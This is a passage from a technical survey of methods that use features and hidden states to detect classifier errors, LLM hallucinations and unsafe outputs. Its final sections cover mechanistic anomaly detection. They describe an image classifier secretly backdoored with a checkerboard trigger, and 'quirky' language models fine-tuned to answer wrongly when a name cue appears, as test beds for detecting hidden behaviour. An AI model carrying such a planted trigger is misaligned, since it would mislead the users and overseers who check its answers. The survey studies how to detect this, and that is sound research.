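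They also prove, under assumptions about how the classes are arranged, that a low enough score means the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier. This is different from being wrong, because the best possible classifier may also misclassify a truly ambiguous image. The theorem does not cover such errors.

The score also depends on features that keep the classes apart. In the medical benchmark, it did well on several datasets but much worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays. Bernhardt and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the features and saw that the classes overlapped more in those two datasets. The overlap probably hurt the score, because the nearest example of another class is then often close even when the prediction is right.

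Tests on modern ImageNet classifiers suggest that the Trust Score finds some confident errors. Shin and Kim compared it with MSP in 385 combinations of classifier and shifted test set. It matched or beat MSP on AUROC in only 17, but on excess AURC in 130. Since AURC weights confident errors heavily, the Trust Score may have put fewer errors among the most trusted predictions while ranking the rest less well. It was also unreliable across networks. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, its AUROC was 0.734 against 0.698 for MSP with one network, but 0.420 against 0.554 with another.

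### Adding a distance to confidence

Instead of replacing MSP, a detector can combine it with information from the features. Simply adding two scores can spoil the ranking of familiar errors if the second score contains no information about them. Xia and Bouganis designed their method, SIRC, to avoid this. It multiplies the classifier's doubt, which is 1 − MSP, by a factor that depends on a second score s:

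(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−(s − a)/σ)).

Here s is a feature score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar images, such as the negative of the residual's length. On familiar data, s has standard deviation σ, and a is three standard deviations below the mean. For an image with an average s, the factor is 1.05, so the doubt hardly changes. The factor rises to 2 when s is three standard deviations below the mean and to about 21 at six, so s matters only when it is far below the mean.

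With the ResNet-50, adding the residual raised the average AUROC from 0.910 to 0.926 for separating nine unfamiliar image sets from correct predictions. The AUROC for detecting errors on familiar images fell by less than 0.002. SIRC therefore rejects unfamiliar images better but does not find more of the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones.

### What MSP leaves out

In October 2026, Shin and Kim addressed that remaining problem with a detector called CANARY. They start from the fact that MSP reduces the whole feature vector to one number. At any point in feature space, MSP changes fastest along its gradient, and a small step at right angles to the gradient leaves it almost unchanged. A ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so there are 767 independent directions at right angles to the gradient. The vertical direction in the cat-and-dog sketch is an example of such a direction.

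This argument does not show that the other directions contain anything useful. Any smooth score that produces a single number has the same limitation. Shin and Kim accept that the argument gives only a necessary condition, so they tested which kinds of distance improve on MSP when combined with it.

They varied three choices in the design of a distance: how to separate the main directions from the residual, which type of distance to use, and whether to compare an image with all the training data or only with its predicted class. On the ViT-B/16, comparing only with the predicted class raised the AUROC the most, by 5.6 percentage points. The choice of how to separate the directions made a difference of 2.1 points, and the type of distance 1.5.

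However, these figures are for the distance used alone. When Shin and Kim combined each version with MSP, the advantage of comparing with the predicted class fell from 5.6 points to about 0.2. A distance to the predicted class largely measures how clearly an image belongs to that class, and MSP already contains most of this information, which they call conditional redundancy. A detector that performs much better alone can therefore add almost nothing to a system that already uses MSP.

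Even so, comparing features with those of the predicted class helped under some natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, the combined detector beat MSP on every network when it used this comparison. When it used all the training data instead, the gain was smaller, and on the ViT-B/16 it did worse than MSP.

### How CANARY works

CANARY requires no retraining and no unfamiliar images. It has five steps:

1. Collect the feature vectors of the training images that the classifier gets right. Compute their mean μ and their first 512 principal components, stored as the columns of a matrix V.
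2. Subtract the mean from each feature vector φ and remove those components, which leaves the residual r = (I − VVᵀ)(φ − μ), where I is the identity matrix.
3. For a new image, take the stored residuals of its predicted class only, and find the distance to the 100th nearest.
4. Turn this distance into a percentile, s_r, which is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Turn MSP into a percentile, s_m, in the same way, so that a high value again means a typical correct image.
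5. Combine the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, and reject images with a low S. Choose the weight w that gives the best AUROC on ordinary validation images.

For example, suppose image A has s_m = 0.60 and s_r = 0.02, so its confidence is fairly normal but its residual is very unusual. Image B has s_m = 0.40 and s_r = 0.50. With w = 0.8, A scores −1.19 and B scores −0.87, so CANARY rejects A first even though its MSP is higher. With w = 0.95, A scores −0.68 and B scores −0.91, so CANARY rejects B first, as MSP would.

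Shin and Kim use nearest neighbours because the residuals are distributed differently in different networks. In two of the six networks they examined, the residuals within a class were close to Gaussian, and fitting a separate Gaussian to each class worked about as well as nearest neighbours. In the other four, extreme values were more common, and nearest neighbours did best.

The second step, removing the main components, seems to matter less than their explanation suggests. When they varied the number removed from none to 90% of the feature dimensions, the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. On Swin-B, a network with a large gain, it changed by less than 0.001 between removing none and removing 512. They argue that the main components duplicate MSP, so keeping them does no harm. An ordinary k-NN distance to the predicted class, computed on the full feature vector, would therefore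 have worked nearly as well. Removing the components mainly saves storage and search time.

### How large are the gains?

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers on 77 shifted sets each, for 385 conditions in total. Seventy-five of the sets came from applying 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the latter containing artistic and other renditions of familiar objects. CANARY matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 382 conditions and on AUROC in 379. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002.

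The average gains were small, as these AUROCs show. SIRC here uses the length of the residual.

| Classifier | MSP, ordinary images | CANARY's weight on MSP | MSP, shifted images | SIRC, shifted images | CANARY, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8471 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8407 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8533 | 0.8576 |
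| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8316 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8317 | 0.8406 |

An increase of 0.0008, as on the ViT-B/16, means CANARY orders about eight more pairs correctly than MSP does out of 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. On EfficientNet-B4, it orders 88 more correctly. The count of 382 out of 385 is good evidence that CANARY is safe to add, but it makes the evidence for a benefit look stronger than it is, because the 75 corrupted sets are versions of the same photographs and so are far from independent tests.

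CANARY helped most where MSP was weakest. Part of this is unavoidable, because a better MSP ranking leaves less room for improvement. Tuning also gives the distance more weight when MSP ranks the validation images less well. To rule out differences in architecture, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. CANARY's average gain was 0.08 percentage points on the version where MSP had an AUROC of 0.878, and 0.42 points on the version where it had 0.865. But fine-tuning also changes the features, so the comparison does not prove that the quality of MSP alone determined the gain.

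Some of the benefit may arise because the distances reflect which classes are difficult. In every network, classes with more widely spread residuals tended to have higher error rates, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64. CANARY computes its percentiles from all the classes together, so an image assigned to a widely spread class tends to get a worse score. Combining MSP with each class's past error rate might therefore provide part of this benefit without measuring distances.

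Some other distances did better than CANARY on particular shifts. On ImageNet-R, the boundary-based detector fDBD, used alone, beat both MSP and CANARY on all five classifiers. It led MSP by 1.3 to 3.8 percentage points, several times CANARY's typical gain, but it was worse than MSP on all five classifiers when the images were corrupted. The relative Mahalanobis score beat CANARY with two of the classifiers on ObjectNet, a separate set of real photographs, but its AUROC averaged only 0.504 on the ViT-B/16's 77 shifted sets. CANARY suits someone who does not know which shift to expect, though fDBD could be a reasonable choice if the classifier will mostly be given drawings, as in ImageNet-R.

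CANARY cannot detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class. Both MSP and the distance then look normal. Shin and Kim suggest that catching these errors would take another source of information, such as the distance to a decision boundary or a check on the raw image.

### When adding a distance makes detection worse

*ShiftGuard*, from November 2026, reports a test in which a simpler distance made results clearly worse. The classifier, a ResNet-18, was right on 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images. The distance measured how far an image's features were from the average for its predicted class, with each feature rescaled by its spread. A logistic regression combined this distance with MSP and entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes.

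| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 |

The extra errors also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. The test required 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. With 250 labelled images for choosing a threshold, MSP met this requirement while accepting 71% of the test images, but the combination of all three scores could not meet it at any threshold. With 1,000 labelled images, the combination accepted 81%, still below MSP's 85%.

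*ShiftGuard* offers three possible explanations without testing them: the distance may repeat information already in MSP, it may be too crude, or the logistic regression may combine the scores badly. The first two could explain why adding the distance did not help. Explaining why it made the result worse requires the third, because a good method of combining scores should give a useless one almost no weight.

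Logistic regression is fitted to give accurate error probabilities, not the best ranking. Adding the distance did almost no harm to the accuracy of those probabilities. But most MSP values were close to 1 (mean 0.981, standard deviation 0.074). The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 is about a hundredth of a standard deviation, so a modest difference in distance can easily outweigh it. This fits the pattern of errors, since the combination did worst among the most trusted images. It had nearly caught up with MSP by the time 90% of images were accepted, letting through 286 errors compared with 283.

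CANARY avoids this problem by using percentiles, which spread out the crowded values, and by choosing its single weight to maximize AUROC. Shin and Kim also had much more data. They tuned the weight on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at a time, while the logistic regression in *ShiftGuard* learned from 1,000 images, of which only 76 were errors.

In another experiment, Shin and Kim combined the kernel PCA reconstruction error with MSP in two ways and found that the choice of method mattered a lot. Multiplying MSP by a factor based on the reconstruction error, as earlier work had done, lowered the AUROC by 5.6 to 10.6 percentage points on four networks. With CANARY's percentiles and tuned weight, the change in AUROC ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 0.35.

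The two studies also tested different situations. CANARY compares an image with individual training examples, while *ShiftGuard* measures distance to class averages computed from only 931 images. *ShiftGuard* used one training run and no shifted images, and its AUROC for MSP was 0.923, higher than on any of the ImageNet classifiers. Given the pattern in CANARY's results, we would expect even a well-combined distance to add very little in *ShiftGuard*.

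## Can hidden states reveal that a language model's answer is false?

A classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, so researchers can compare an input's feature vector with those of training examples from the same class. A language model has no such list because its possible answers are practically unlimited. Kang, Bakman and colleagues point out two further differences in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). The model produces a new probability distribution at every token, so a 200-token answer involves 200 choices, each with its own hidden state at every layer. The task also depends on the prompt, so the same model may translate a letter in one conversation and solve an equation in the next.

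"Distance from the training data" also has to be redefined for large language models, because their training text is usually secret and far too big to store as hidden states. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) adds that the training text would be a poor standard anyway, since a model may do badly on parts of it. Researchers therefore measure distance from a smaller reference set that they choose. A large distance from ordinary web text suggests that a passage is unusual, while a large distance from answers that someone has checked suggests that it is unlike the answers the model is known to have got right.

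### Distances for whole answers

The simplest approach averages the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer and computes the Mahalanobis distance of this average from the reference set. Researchers had already found that such distances detect unfamiliar inputs to translation and summarization models. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested whether the distances also detect bad answers from two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on eleven datasets of questions, summaries and arithmetic.

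They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Suppose we discard the answers that the detector rates most suspicious first and track the average quality of the rest. PRR is the detector's improvement over random discarding, divided by the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. If average quality is 0.60 with random discarding, 0.80 with a perfect ranking and 0.65 with the detector, the PRR is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25.

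For whole-answer distances, the PRR was close to zero or negative in most cases. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and even there the distances did no better than the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The relative Mahalanobis score had the same problem.

Averaging an answer's token vectors may hide the part that matters. Suppose 99 tokens of a 100-token answer are exactly at the reference mean and one is 10 units away. The averaged vector is only 0.1 units from the mean, so its squared distance is 0.01. Averaging the tokens' squared distances instead gives 1.

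### The token-level method

Vazhentsev and colleagues' own method measures the distance token by token:

1. Have the model answer a set of training prompts, grade the answers, and keep the tokens of those that pass.
2. At each layer, compute the mean and covariance of these tokens' hidden states.
3. For a new answer, compute every token's squared Mahalanobis distance at every layer, and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
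4. Different layers give similar numbers, so reduce them to their first ten principal components.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts an answer's quality from these ten values, using graded answers held back from step 2. The probability of the whole answer can serve as an extra input.

The method is supervised, since steps 1 and 5 both use labels. The grading in step 1 matters because the token-level distances performed consistently worse when the reference set included bad answers as well as good ones, with a PRR 0.2 to 0.3 lower on two of the datasets. Middle layers usually gave better results than the last one.

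The table shows the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B. "Distances" here means the regression on relative Mahalanobis scores.

| Task | Answer probability | Distances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
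| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MedQUAD (long medical answers) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |

The distances did better than the answer's probability on exams, arithmetic and long medical answers, but not on the other four tasks. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall most directly, they did much worse than the probability and added almost nothing to it. A model scored the medical answers by comparing each one with a reference text, so a low score could mean that an answer was incomplete or irrelevant rather than false.

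Combining the two inputs helped most on MMLU, where it roughly doubled the PRR achieved with the probability alone. The method added only 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that sample and compare several answers added 315% to 700%.

Long answers often mix true and false claims, so Vazhentsev and colleagues also scored individual claims written by another model, Mistral 7B. The distances had an AUROC of 0.647 for finding false claims, compared with 0.620 for the claim's probability. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which ignores alternative wordings with the same meaning, reached 0.716. Combining CCP with the distances raised the AUROC to 0.750.

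### Where density scores rank in 2026

Density scores without the final regression did poorly in a much broader comparison published in May 2026. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty estimators on four tasks and three models, for 12 combinations. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12. A third density score, which uses a covariance estimate that resists outliers, was among the five worst in seven.

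Agnimo and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of false answers may be as typical as those of true answers, because the model generates both by the same process. They add that the reference data, the layer and other design choices could also affect the result.

CCP offered one of the best compromises between average accuracy and consistency. So did CocoaMSP, which combines an answer's probability with how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. But no estimator was reliable everywhere. The rankings of estimators on different tasks were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.13.

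The four tasks did not all measure falsehood. One counted an answer as hallucinated if the supplied document did not support it, even if the answer was true. Another asked about things that don't exist and counted an answer as a failure if it treated them as real.

Answer length was a strong predictor of unsupported statements on the task with supplied documents. For Llama 2 13B, token count had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the estimators. The share of answers with an unsupported statement rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. Within each fifth, token count barely predicted which answers had one. A detector that responds to length can therefore score well without locating any error.

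Human labels for that task existed only for answers from certain older models, so Agnimo and colleagues used Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2. The ranking may differ for the much stronger models of late 2026, whose hidden states are often unavailable to outside researchers.

### Three types of failure in GPT-2

A single distance might fail because false answers arise in several ways. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, proposes three types, each with its own position relative to clusters of related words:

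- **Centre-drift.** The prompt gives little direction, and the model drifts towards common, generic words near the centre of the space.
- **Wrong-well convergence.** The model settles in a coherent cluster that doesn't fit the context, such as river banks in a question about finance.
- **Coverage gap.** The prompt combines ideas that the training data never combined, and no cluster fits.

Korun found the necessary kind of cluster in all 11 models examined. However, the study used static embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the model processes any context. It did not examine false answers, and Korun notes that the statistics measure the structure of the embeddings, not truth.

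In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) then tried to induce the three types in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Each type had 15 prompts, such as "It is", which gave almost no context, "The bank announced record levels of", which was ambiguous, and "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene", which was meant to fall into a coverage gap. GPT-2 continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times.

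Only the coverage-gap prompts differed from the others, and they differed in the length of their vectors, not in their direction. Their last-layer hidden states had an average length of 237, compared with 246 for weak context and 244 for ambiguity. They were the shortest in 19 of the 20 runs, but the difference from either of the other types was statistically significant in at most four. The static embeddings of the generated words showed a clearer difference, but there the coverage-gap vectors were longer. Korun attributes this to technical prompts leading the model to choose rarer words. No measure distinguished weak context from ambiguity.

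The experiment also showed that treating tokens as independent observations can inflate the number of significant results. Each type produced 15 × 60 = 900 tokens per run, but tokens from the same continuation share a topic and context, so their hidden states are alike. When Korun treated all 900 as independent, one measure of direction differed significantly between two types in 80% of runs. With one average per prompt, it did so in 5% of runs, about what chance alone would produce. Across the comparisons, counting tokens separately made significant results 4 to 16 times as common. A paper that reports a tiny p-value from thousands of tokens may therefore have only a few dozen independent observations.

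Korun also found that the coverage-gap states were more than 99% similar to normal ones. He concluded that GPT-2 does not represent failure as a large departure from its usual states. But GPT-2's hidden states point in nearly the same direction whatever the text, so a similarity of 99% is weak evidence on its own. Korun suggests removing this common component and rescaling the rest, much as Mahalanobis distance does.

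More importantly, nobody checked whether the generated text was false. The experiment compared kinds of prompt, and "It is" may have no correct continuation. The result is better evidence about unfamiliar inputs than about wrong answers.

### Geometry from an outside encoder

Some geometric detectors use only the text of a model's answer. They pass it to a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a whole text into one vector. This works with commercial models whose hidden states are not available, but it misses any sign of uncertainty that doesn't appear in the text.

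*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) predicts that a measure based on angles between such an encoder's vectors will miss a wrong fact in a correct frame. Encoders learn to place texts close together when they share a topic, vocabulary and form. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both short, natural answers to a question about Australia's capital, so their vectors should lie in nearly the same direction from the question's vector.

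Marín tested this on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, each with one true answer and one false answer based on a common misconception. The detector took the direction from each question's vector to its answer's vector and compared it with the average direction for true answers. Its AUROC on held-out questions was 0.535, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Plain similarity between question and answer scored 0.365, because the false answers tended to be closer to the question.

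A logistic regression trained on the encoder's vectors did better, at 0.731. Marín argues that the regression had learned writing style, since the true answers in this dataset are longer and more hedged. That is plausible, but only a test with answers matched for length and tone could confirm it. Marín also acknowledges that there is no general proof that such errors are inseparable.

False answers that change the vocabulary are easier to detect. Marín asked a person without expert knowledge to answer 212 questions from memory, which produced mistakes like those of someone bluffing. With four encoders, the correct answer lay closer to the question than the false one did for 69% to 78% of the questions. The rate was 88% in topics where an invented mechanism brings in words from a neighbouring subject, such as protein folding in an answer about gene editing. In topics with a rigid form, such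 as explanations of programming commands, it was 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A real detector has a harder task because it has to classify a single answer without the correct one for comparison.

On HaluEval, a benchmark of false answers written by ChatGPT, the same comparison succeeded 88% to 97% of the time. Marín attributes this to traces left by instructing a model to write falsehoods. But when Claude wrote deliberately false answers to the 212 questions, the rate was only 73% to 76%, about the same as for the human's answers, so instructions to lie can't be the whole explanation. HaluEval's true and false answers also differ much more in the encoders' space.

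In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models answer 200 questions about recent events. They collected 150 answers to each question and had Claude label them as correct or false. Correct answers formed tighter clusters than false ones, which makes sense because there are many ways to be wrong. But the clusters overlapped heavily. The average distance between a correct and a false answer was only 1.13 times the average distance within the two groups.

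The ratio rose to 7.26 along the single direction that best separated the groups, which was found using the labels. Part of this increase is automatic, because with 384 dimensions per vector and at most 150 answers per question, some direction will separate almost any labelling. The 87% accuracy on held-out answers is better evidence that the groups differ.

On Mistral 7B, the accuracy was 86.8% and the F1 score 92.1%. Both can be true only if roughly three quarters or more of the answers belonged to one class, so the accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing that class, which would already do fairly well. The method also needs 30 to 50 labelled answers to every question, and anyone who can label them already knows the answer. It could save work when labelling a large dataset, but it can't help a user check the answer to a new question.

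### Errors that the model repeats

The hardest errors to detect are those that a model repeats with confidence. To study them, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the answers agreed in meaning, whether right or wrong. Two scores based on the spread of the hidden states had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.76 on this subset. On one reading-comprehension dataset, the AUROC of one score fell from 0.68 for all answers to 0.59 for the consistent ones.

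Liew and colleagues propose measuring how sensitive the model is instead of where its hidden states lie. They suggest that a fact learned from many contexts stays stable under small changes, while a memorized error is fragile because it was fit to only a few examples. Their method treats the model's answer as correct and computes the gradient, the change in the weights that would make the main name in the answer more likely. It then adds random noise to the vectors representing the question and computes the gradient again. The score is the length of the first gradient multiplied by one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is high when the first gradient is large and the noise changes its direction substantially.

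The AUROC on the consistent answers was between 0.70 and 0.78, the highest in all six combinations of model and dataset. The lead was large on reading comprehension (0.78 against 0.66 for the next best method with Llama 3) but as small as 0.005 elsewhere. The score is related to confidence, because the gradient tends to grow as the model's probability for its answer falls. Liew and colleagues also warn that the score may flag rare true facts, because a model may have memorized those from a few examples too.

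### Reasoning as a path

When a model solves a problem in steps, a detector can look for the step where the reasoning goes wrong. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, average the hidden states of the tokens in each step, which turns a solution into a path through representation space. They expect the path to be smooth while the steps are correct and to veer suddenly at the first error.

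They built two detectors, a teacher and a student. The teacher centres each path on the average of its correct steps and projects it onto directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps. It then measures each step's distance from the centre, the length of the move from the previous step, and how sharply the path changes speed or direction. A small network turns these measurements into a probability of error. The student is a recurrent network that reads the raw hidden states of the whole solution and learns from step labels and the teacher's outputs.

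The table gives results on two collections of mathematical solutions with a label for every step. "First error" is how often the detector correctly located the first error.

| Detector | ProcessBench, AUROC | ProcessBench, first error | PRM800K, AUROC | PRM800K, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.910 | 69% | 0.985 | 88% |
| Student | 0.750 | 34% | 0.998 | 93% |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 24% | 0.913 | 69% |
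| Token entropy | 0.571 | 46% | 0.545 | 44% |

The teacher can't be used in practice, because it needs to know which steps are correct before it can centre the path. Alvarez and Baheri present it as an upper bound that shows how much geometric information the hidden states contain. That reading is too generous, because centring the path with the labels would make errors look like outliers with any model and on any dataset, even if every step's vector were a random draw from the same distribution. In a solution with four correct steps, the average would include those steps and leave out the incorrect ones. The expected squared distance from the average would then be 0.75 times the variance for a correct step and 1.25 times for an incorrect one.

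The student, which is the fairer test, beat the linear probe on both collections, but on ProcessBench it located the first error less often than token entropy did. Token entropy is a simple measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are for each word. Some of the student's lead over the probe may come from the position of the steps rather than from geometry. Every step after the first error counts as wrong, so later steps are more likely to be marked wrong, and a network that processes the whole solution can learn this pattern.

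When Alvarez and Baheri trained the student on one language model and tested it on another, its AUROC fell from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59. This is not surprising, since nothing makes separately trained models use the same coordinates for the same idea. It is more worrying that the AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63 when they tested the student on a dataset left out of training. On TruthfulQA, it dropped from 0.965 to 0.514. If true and false answers in that dataset differ in style, as Marín argues, the student may have learned to recognize the style.

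### Distance without labels, and probes trained on errors

Most of the encouraging results with hidden states come from detectors trained on labelled answers. These results support the claim that hidden states contain information about errors on a known task, but not that false answers lie far from true ones. Unsupervised distance methods assume this separation, and Agnimo and colleagues' rankings are evidence against it.

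A trained detector is broadly useful only if it works on new tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this by training on all but one of their datasets and testing on the one left out. They compared SAPLMA, an established probe that reads the hidden states directly, with their own regression, which also took the answer's probability as an input. The table gives the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test set | Answer probability | SAPLMA, same task | SAPLMA, other tasks | Distances and probability, same task | Distances and probability, other tasks |
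|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.091 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.481 | −0.097 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.129 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.009 | 0.353 | 0.122 |

The probe was almost useless on new tasks. The regression kept more of its performance, but the comparison favours it because one of its inputs, the answer's probability, needs no training. On MMLU, the regression did much better than that probability alone, even though none of the training tasks was multiple choice, so the distances had added information that transferred. On the medical and misconception questions, it did worse than the probability alone.

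Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried a more cautious combination of the probability and distance rankings. On new tasks, its PRR was never more than 0.04 below that of probability alone, and on MMLU it was 0.37 higher. It did better on MMLU after training on other tasks (0.770) than after training on MMLU itself (0.609), so the size of that gain may depend on how the tuning happened to weight the two rankings.

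## Can hidden states warn of harmful or untrustworthy outputs?

A language model's answer can be harmful or false without being both, so a detector for one problem may miss the other. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) therefore describes a probe that computes two separate scores from the model's hidden states at every token. One estimates how unsafe the answer is so far, and the other estimates how likely it is to contain hallucinations.

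Harmful text, too, can be ordinary. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Text* that harmful requests can be fluent and coherent, so a filter that looks for odd wording misses them. The answers can also look normal, because dangerous chemistry appears in textbooks and scam emails imitate real ones.

Harm can also depend on things outside the text. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, distinguishes overt hate speech from language that offends only in certain contexts or only certain people. A model computes the same hidden states for the same text, whoever reads it, so a detector that uses only those states cannot find harm that depends on the reader.

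Plenty of unusual text, such as a poem in a rare dialect, is harmless. Unusual activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for harm, but they could still be a useful warning if most of the harmful text a model handles is unusual.

### Learning only what is safe

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that safety should rest on knowing what is acceptable, because nobody can list every threat in advance. Their system learns the distribution of acceptable prompts and flags prompts that fall far from it. It achieved state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks without training on harmful examples, and a version trained only on safe English text also worked in more than 14 languages.

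Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested the same idea on hidden states. They collected about 206,000 safe examples for each of six open-weight models, took the hidden state at the last token of the model's reply, and fitted several detectors to the safe examples alone. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on both safe and unsafe examples. The unsafe examples were requests for harmful content, hateful language and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. These are the results for the five larger models:

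| Model | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Probe, AUROC | Mahalanobis, share caught at 5% false alarms | Probe, share caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.993 | 46% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.972 | 41% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 46% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.990 | 42% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.983 | 64% | 94% |

Chen and colleagues' own methods express each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. They then sort the safe examples into clusters and compare a new reply only with its nearest cluster. These methods caught between 26% and 72% of the unsafe examples at the same false-alarm rate, so they too fell well short of the probe.

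New kinds of harmless text worsened detection much more. When Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets that were absent from training, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help, the AUROC of their simpler method fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On the smallest model, a harmless example received a higher anomaly score than a harmful one about three quarters of the time. The detector was responding to novelty, and the new harmless text was more novel than the harmful text.

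They fixed this by rescaling the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. The AUROC rose to at least 0.962 on every model, because the two kinds of text mostly fell into different clusters. However, the labelled examples came from the same datasets as the test examples, and on Llama 3 that 1% was at least 600 unsafe examples. The fix works when someone has already noticed a problem, but the experiment does not show whether it works on topics that nobody anticipated.

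The unsafe categories also describe the request the model received, while the hidden states come from its reply, which may have been a refusal. A detector can therefore score well here by recognizing harmful requests. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect harmful prompts from hidden states. *ForeSight* (2026) instead uses the hidden states after the first token of an answer to predict whether an external evaluator will label the finished answer as harmful.

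### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The same statistics might reveal that a model reached its answer in an unusual way. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane" in response to either the wings or a small checkerboard pattern that someone had secretly trained it to label "airplane". If the picture does show an airplane, checking the answer will not reveal which one the classifier responded to. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed in 2022, aims to flag the abnormal process without anyone having to understand how the normal or abnormal process works. The usual version fits a Mahalanobis detector, or something similar, to the activations from a set of trusted cases and flags any new case that lies far from them. The trusted answers must be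 right, and the model must also have reached them in the normal way.

### Models with a planted quirk

Few models are known to reason abnormally, so researchers build them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. Under one faulty rule, a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. Under another, a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high.

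They built their detector using only Alice's easy questions, so it had no examples of Bob's answers. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the correct answer, then combined the probes' outputs into a vector with one number per layer. They fitted a Gaussian to these vectors and used the Mahalanobis distance to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The average AUROC was 0.94 with ordinary logistic-regression probes and 0.95 with the best type of probe. The detector did worst on three tasks where the models' behavior differed less between Alice and Bob.

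In this test, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every abnormal one said "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used the other 12 and 12 Bob-like names. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the change improved detection only on modular addition. On the other tasks, detection was no better and often much worse.

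They also compared many kinds of feature and score on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the AUROC for detectors fitted only on trusted data, next to Mallen and colleagues' results with logistic-regression probes.

| Task | 2023 test | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
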